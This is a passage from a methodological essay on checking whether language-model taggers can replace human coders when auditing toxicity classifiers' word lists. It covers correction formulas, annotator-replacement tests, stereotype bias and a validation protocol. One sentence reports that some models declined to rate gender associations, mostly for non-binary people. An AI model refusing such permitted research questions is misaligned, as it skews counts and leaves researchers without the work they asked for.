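where h is the share that the person flags in the sample, m is the share that the model flags in the same sample, and M is the share that the model flags on the whole list. Suppose that the model flags 23.25% of the list. In a random sample of 100 words, it flags 26 and the person flags 21. With λ set to 1, the corrected share is 21 + (23.25 − 26), or 18.25%. The sample happened to contain more flagged words than the list as a whole, so the formula lowers the person's figure slightly.

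*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the version with λ = 1 is unbiased at any sample size and doesn't require an estimate of the recall or the false positive rate. The auditor can also choose λ to make the estimate more precise. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model's labels are biased, and with a suitable λ it is at least as precise as one from the human labels alone.

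How much work this saves depends on how good the model's tags are. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of human labels needed falls by R², the share of the variation in the human labels that the model's labels explain. For GPT-3.5-Turbo and expert 1, R² is about 0.46, so 54 hand-coded words plus the model's tags would give about as precise an estimate as 100 hand-coded words alone. With a sample of 100 from the list of 400, the margin of error would be about 6.5 points using the human tags alone and 4.8 points after adding the model's tags.

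For a word list there is an even better design. A person can check every flagged word and a random sample of the rest, so that

corrected number = confirmed flagged words + unflagged words × share of protected words in the sample

If the person confirms 61 of the 93 flagged words and finds 4 protected words in a sample of 100 from the other 307, the estimate is 61 + 307 × 0.04, or about 73 of the 400 words (18%). The person codes 193 words by hand, and the margin of error is roughly 2.3 points. Coding all 400 would remove this error, so sampling is mainly useful for an auditor with many lists.

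The auditor should also keep the probability the model gives to each label, not just the most likely label. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that this can noticeably improve the precision of corrected estimates. For a tagger that votes several times, the share of votes for each category could serve the same purpose.

### Why before-and-after comparisons can mislead

Tagging errors don't cancel when the same model tags two lists. They shrink the difference between the lists if the error rates are the same for both, and can reverse it if the rates differ.

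Suppose that a list of 400 words contains 80 protected words. The tagger catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, so it flags 72 + 16 = 88 words. After retraining, the classifier's new list contains 84 protected words, but many of them are now slang or the names of small religions, and the tagger catches only 60%. It flags about 50 + 16 = 66 words. The count falls by a quarter even though the number of protected words rose. Correcting both counts with the error rates from the first list gives 80 and 54, which makes the false improvement look even bigger.

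Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this problem for language models that grade other models' answers. Youden's J, which equals r − e, measures how well a grader separates right answers from wrong ones. Reusing one set of error rates for two models creates a bias that grows in proportion to 1/J. In a simulation with a J of 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, correcting the comparison this way moved it further from the truth. Mistral Large showed a similar gap in practice when it graded answers to biology questions, with a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. In one of the two subjects that Fiedler studied in detail, sharing the error rates gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model.

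In Greco and colleagues' study, the model's error rates may well have changed after the deletions from the training data, because those deletions followed the model's own tags. If expert 1 is right, the deletions covered 32 words that were not protected and missed 11 that were. The number of words the model tagged as protected then fell from 93 to 37, a drop of 60%. Suppose the 11 missed words are still on the list. If 25 of the 37 tags are correct, the true number of protected words fell from 72 to 36, a drop of 50%. If all 37 are correct, it fell from 72 to 48, a drop of a third. Someone would have to tag the second list by hand to find the true drop.

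### The dispute over language models as coders

Greco and colleagues took the idea of using a language model from Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli's *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023), an early and influential paper. The model also did better than the crowd in the word comparison, but the crowd is a weak standard. The two experts' tags were much closer to each other than to the crowd's or the model's.

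Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested whether researchers who use a model's labels reach the same conclusions as those who use human labels. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models, collected 13 million labels, and used them to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos are more right-wing on economics than another's. The conclusions were wrong in about 31% of cases for the best models and 50% for the smallest. The most common mistake was to miss a real effect. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for classifying ideology or framing.

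These figures measure how often conclusions were wrong, so they do not mean that a third of an audit's tags are wrong. Baumann and colleagues counted a conclusion as wrong if, for instance, an effect was statistically significant with one set of labels and not with the other. Errors were most common near the usual significance threshold, where the rate approached 70%. An auditor who asks whether one classifier has a higher flagged share than another is drawing the same kind of yes-or-no conclusion, and is most likely to get it wrong when the difference is small. Reporting a flagged share of about 20% involves no such conclusion.

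They also found that high agreement between human coders did not predict a low risk, so the kappa of 0.81 between the experts doesn't show that a model can do the task. The wording of the prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk, compared with 21% for the task, so careful prompting can't replace checking the model on the task at hand.

Prompt wording still matters when someone wants a particular result. Baumann and colleagues could make 94.4% of non-existent effects look significant, and hide 98.1% of real ones, by choosing among the models and a handful of paraphrased prompts. A supplier that audits its own classifier could try several prompts and publish the result with the lowest flagged share.

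Human labels gave the best protection against false findings. With just 100 human labels and no model labels, the false positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% for uncorrected mixtures of human and model labels. Statistical corrections also reduced false positives, but they raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. A corrected flagged share has a wider margin of error than the raw share appears to have, so an auditor who corrects properly will confirm fewer differences between classifiers.

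### Testing whether a model can replace a coder

A kappa of 0.67 does not come with a rule for deciding whether it is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose one that compares the model with individual people. It needs at least three human coders and 50 to 100 items, and works as follows:

1. Leave out one coder, and use the others as the standard.
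2. For each item, check whether the model or the left-out coder agrees better with the others. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model does at least as well as the left-out coder, after allowing it a margin ε because it is cheaper.
4. Repeat this for every coder, and correct for running several tests. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

On nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed the test with at least one type of prompt. Greco and colleagues' data don't meet the test's requirements because there were only two experts, and leaving one out makes the other the only standard.

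An auditor also has to choose the margin carefully, because most listed words are unprotected. A tagger that never flags a word agrees with expert 1 on 82% of words, while expert 2 agrees with expert 1 on 94.5%. With a margin of 20 points, this useless tagger would pass. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test for unbalanced labels, which suits a word list.

Their test requires the same people to code every item, whereas crowdworkers usually code only a few each. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, solve this by comparing groups of votes. A program draws three human votes for each item and measures the overall agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does but can handle any number of coders. It then replaces one vote per item with the model's and measures the agreement again. It repeats this many times with randomly drawn items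 and votes. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the repetitions,

agreement with the model + 0.1 × (1 − human agreement) > human agreement

The middle term allows disagreement to rise by up to 10%. If human agreement is 0.60, for example, agreement has to stay above 0.56 when the model is included. About 100 items are often enough, although tasks with only two possible labels need more. Omar and colleagues advise against the test if human agreement is below 0.2, because at very low levels even random answers can pass.

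The test covered 18 models and 20 datasets. With one standard type of prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%), and with the best prompt for each combination they passed in 95 (47%). The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. No model passed on a dataset about measuring hate speech, a subject close to that of a toxicity audit. The test itself seems to work, since on a set of images with known correct labels, 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

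NLPGuard's crowd data would suit this test, with about five votes per word from changing groups of people. But passing it would only show that the model is as good as a typical crowdworker, and the crowd's majority vote had a precision of 49% against expert 1.

### Stereotypes in the tagger

Random errors mostly make a flagged share less precise. Stereotypes are a bigger problem because they make a tagger better at recognising words about some groups than about others. The risk is greatest for proxy words, where the statutory definitions give little help.

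Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, measured this kind of association. They collected 316 descriptions, such as "a chiseled jawline", and asked 304 people in the United States how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has each feature. People associated 53% of the descriptions significantly more with one gender than with the others. The researchers then asked 16 language models the same question.

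The models' ratings only partly matched people's. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an average correlation of 0.67 with the human ratings, and the weakest had 0.17. For women and non-binary people, a typical model predicted the average rating about as well as a single human rater did, but the match for men was weaker. The models also avoided the ends of the seven-point scale, where people placed many of the descriptions. Some models declined to answer, mostly when the question was about non-binary people.

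Each of these patterns could distort a count of proxy words. If an auditor flags words rated at least 6, a model that favors mid-scale ratings will miss strong proxies. If the model's ratings match people's less closely for men than for women, its tags will be less reliable for male proxies. If the software records a refusal as "none", the count will be too low for whichever group the model refuses to discuss more often. These problems are less likely with words that name an attribute, such as "woman", because tagging them doesn't require judging how strong an association is.

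Asking the same model many times doesn't make up for a narrow set of associations. In *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms*, Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2024) asked three models for three associations with each of more than 11,000 words, repeating the request 100 times per word. People who had done the same task produced 116,640 different responses. Llama 3 came close with 105,367, but Mistral produced 41,369 and Haiku only 15,275. Some of the variety in the larger sets comes from nonsense answers. Still, 100 votes from Haiku don't represent 100 people, and a proxy familiar mainly within one community might never come up.

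A language model can also make mistakes when an auditor asks it to write up the results. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five models turn SHAP scores into explanations for people who had been refused credit, promotion or admission, or assigned remedial classes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described the direction of a feature's influence correctly 98.6% of the time, but the two smallest models did so only 71% and 76% of the time. Most of the errors were plausible but false statements that presented something in a person's favour as a reason for the refusal.

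These errors affected some groups more than others. In data about employees, having one to five years of experience counted in a person's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed the direction in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had that amount of experience, so the model got the direction of the most important feature right for 37% of women and 70% of men. The two most accurate models showed no such gap. NLPGuard's tagger doesn't receive the attribution scores, so it can't make this mistake. But a model that writes an audit report could rely on prior associations and describe "gay" as raising toxicity scores, even if the word no longer raises them in that classifier. The auditor should take the scores and their signs directly from the software.

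### Whose judgement counts as correct

The error rates above treat expert 1's tags as correct, and using expert 2's would change them. Both experts flagged the same 58 of the 400 words, and at least one flagged 80, so the share of protected words is between 14.5% and 20%, depending on how disagreements are counted. The model flagged 23%, which is above that range. This is better evidence that it overcounts than a comparison with either expert alone.

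Coders can check words that name an attribute against the legal definitions. "Canadian", for example, falls under race in the Equality Act even if most annotators disagree. Trained coders who know the definitions should therefore decide these cases. What a word suggests, or whether it is a slur, depends more on the reader, and members of the group concerned may recognise references that others miss.

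It is unclear how much coders' backgrounds affect their labels. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, analysed tweets that had each been labelled as sexist or not by six people. They report that demographic factors account for about 8% of the variation in the labels, far less than the content of the tweets.

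Their published variances suggest that the 8% is the fixed residual variance in their type of model, not an effect of demographics. The variances are 33.72 for tweets, 5.54 for individual coders and 0.30 for language. The fixed residual is π²/3, or about 3.29, which brings the total to 42.85. The residual is 7.7% of that total, while tweets account for 79% and individual coders for 13%. Some demographic differences were still large. With other factors held equal, the odds that a coder living in Africa would call a tweet sexist were 0.06 times those for a coder in Europe.

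Mohammadi and colleagues tried using models in place of the missing coders, telling each model to answer as a person of a given gender, age, ethnicity, education and region. For GPT-4o, the results changed by no more than two points. For Llama 3.3 70B on Spanish tweets, F1 fell from 0.62 to 0.51. An auditor who wants a particular group's view therefore has to ask members of that group.

*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) offers a way to do this on a limited budget, by combining a model's labels with human ones to estimate each demographic group's average view. It collects more human labels from the groups whose views the model predicts worst. Omar and colleagues suggest running their replacement test separately for each group. In their simulations, a model that followed the larger of two groups usually passed the ordinary test despite not representing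 the smaller group. Separate tests require at least three votes per item from every group. NLPGuard's crowd was half male and half female, so each word received only about two and a half votes from each sex, and far fewer from any ethnic minority.

### A validation protocol

An auditor can check a tagger in the following way before publishing a flagged share.

1. Fix the model, the prompt and the settings, using practice words that will not be part of the check. Keep a record of every version tried and publish it with the results, so that readers can see whether the auditor chose a convenient one.

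2. Recruit at least three coders who have studied the legal definitions. For proxies and slurs, add a panel that includes members of the groups concerned, with at least three votes per word from each group whose view the audit reports.

3. For each list, select all the flagged words and a random sample of at least 100 of the others. If the list has only a few hundred words, select all of them.

4. Mix the words from all the lists, including those from before and after retraining, and remove duplicates. Where the tags depend on context, keep one entry for each meaning and show the coders the same sentences that the model received. Don't show them the model's tags or which list a word came from.

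5. Have the coders work separately, and record their answers before they discuss any disagreements. Report the kappa for each pair of coders, and for the model with each coder.

6. Run the alternative annotator test in its version for unbalanced labels, or Omar and colleagues' test if different people coded different words. If the model fails, use human tags for the headline figure.

7. Report precision and recall for each protected category. Where a category has only a handful of words, list the errors instead, because a percentage would be too uncertain.

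8. Correct the flagged share of each list with that list's own hand-coded words, and give a margin of error. For a comparison of two classifiers, give the margin of error for the difference as well.

9. Publish the disputed words, together with the flagged share under the strictest and the broadest reading of them. For the experts' tags of the toxic list, that would be 14.5% and 20%.

10. Repeat the check whenever the model, the prompt, the language or the type of text changes.
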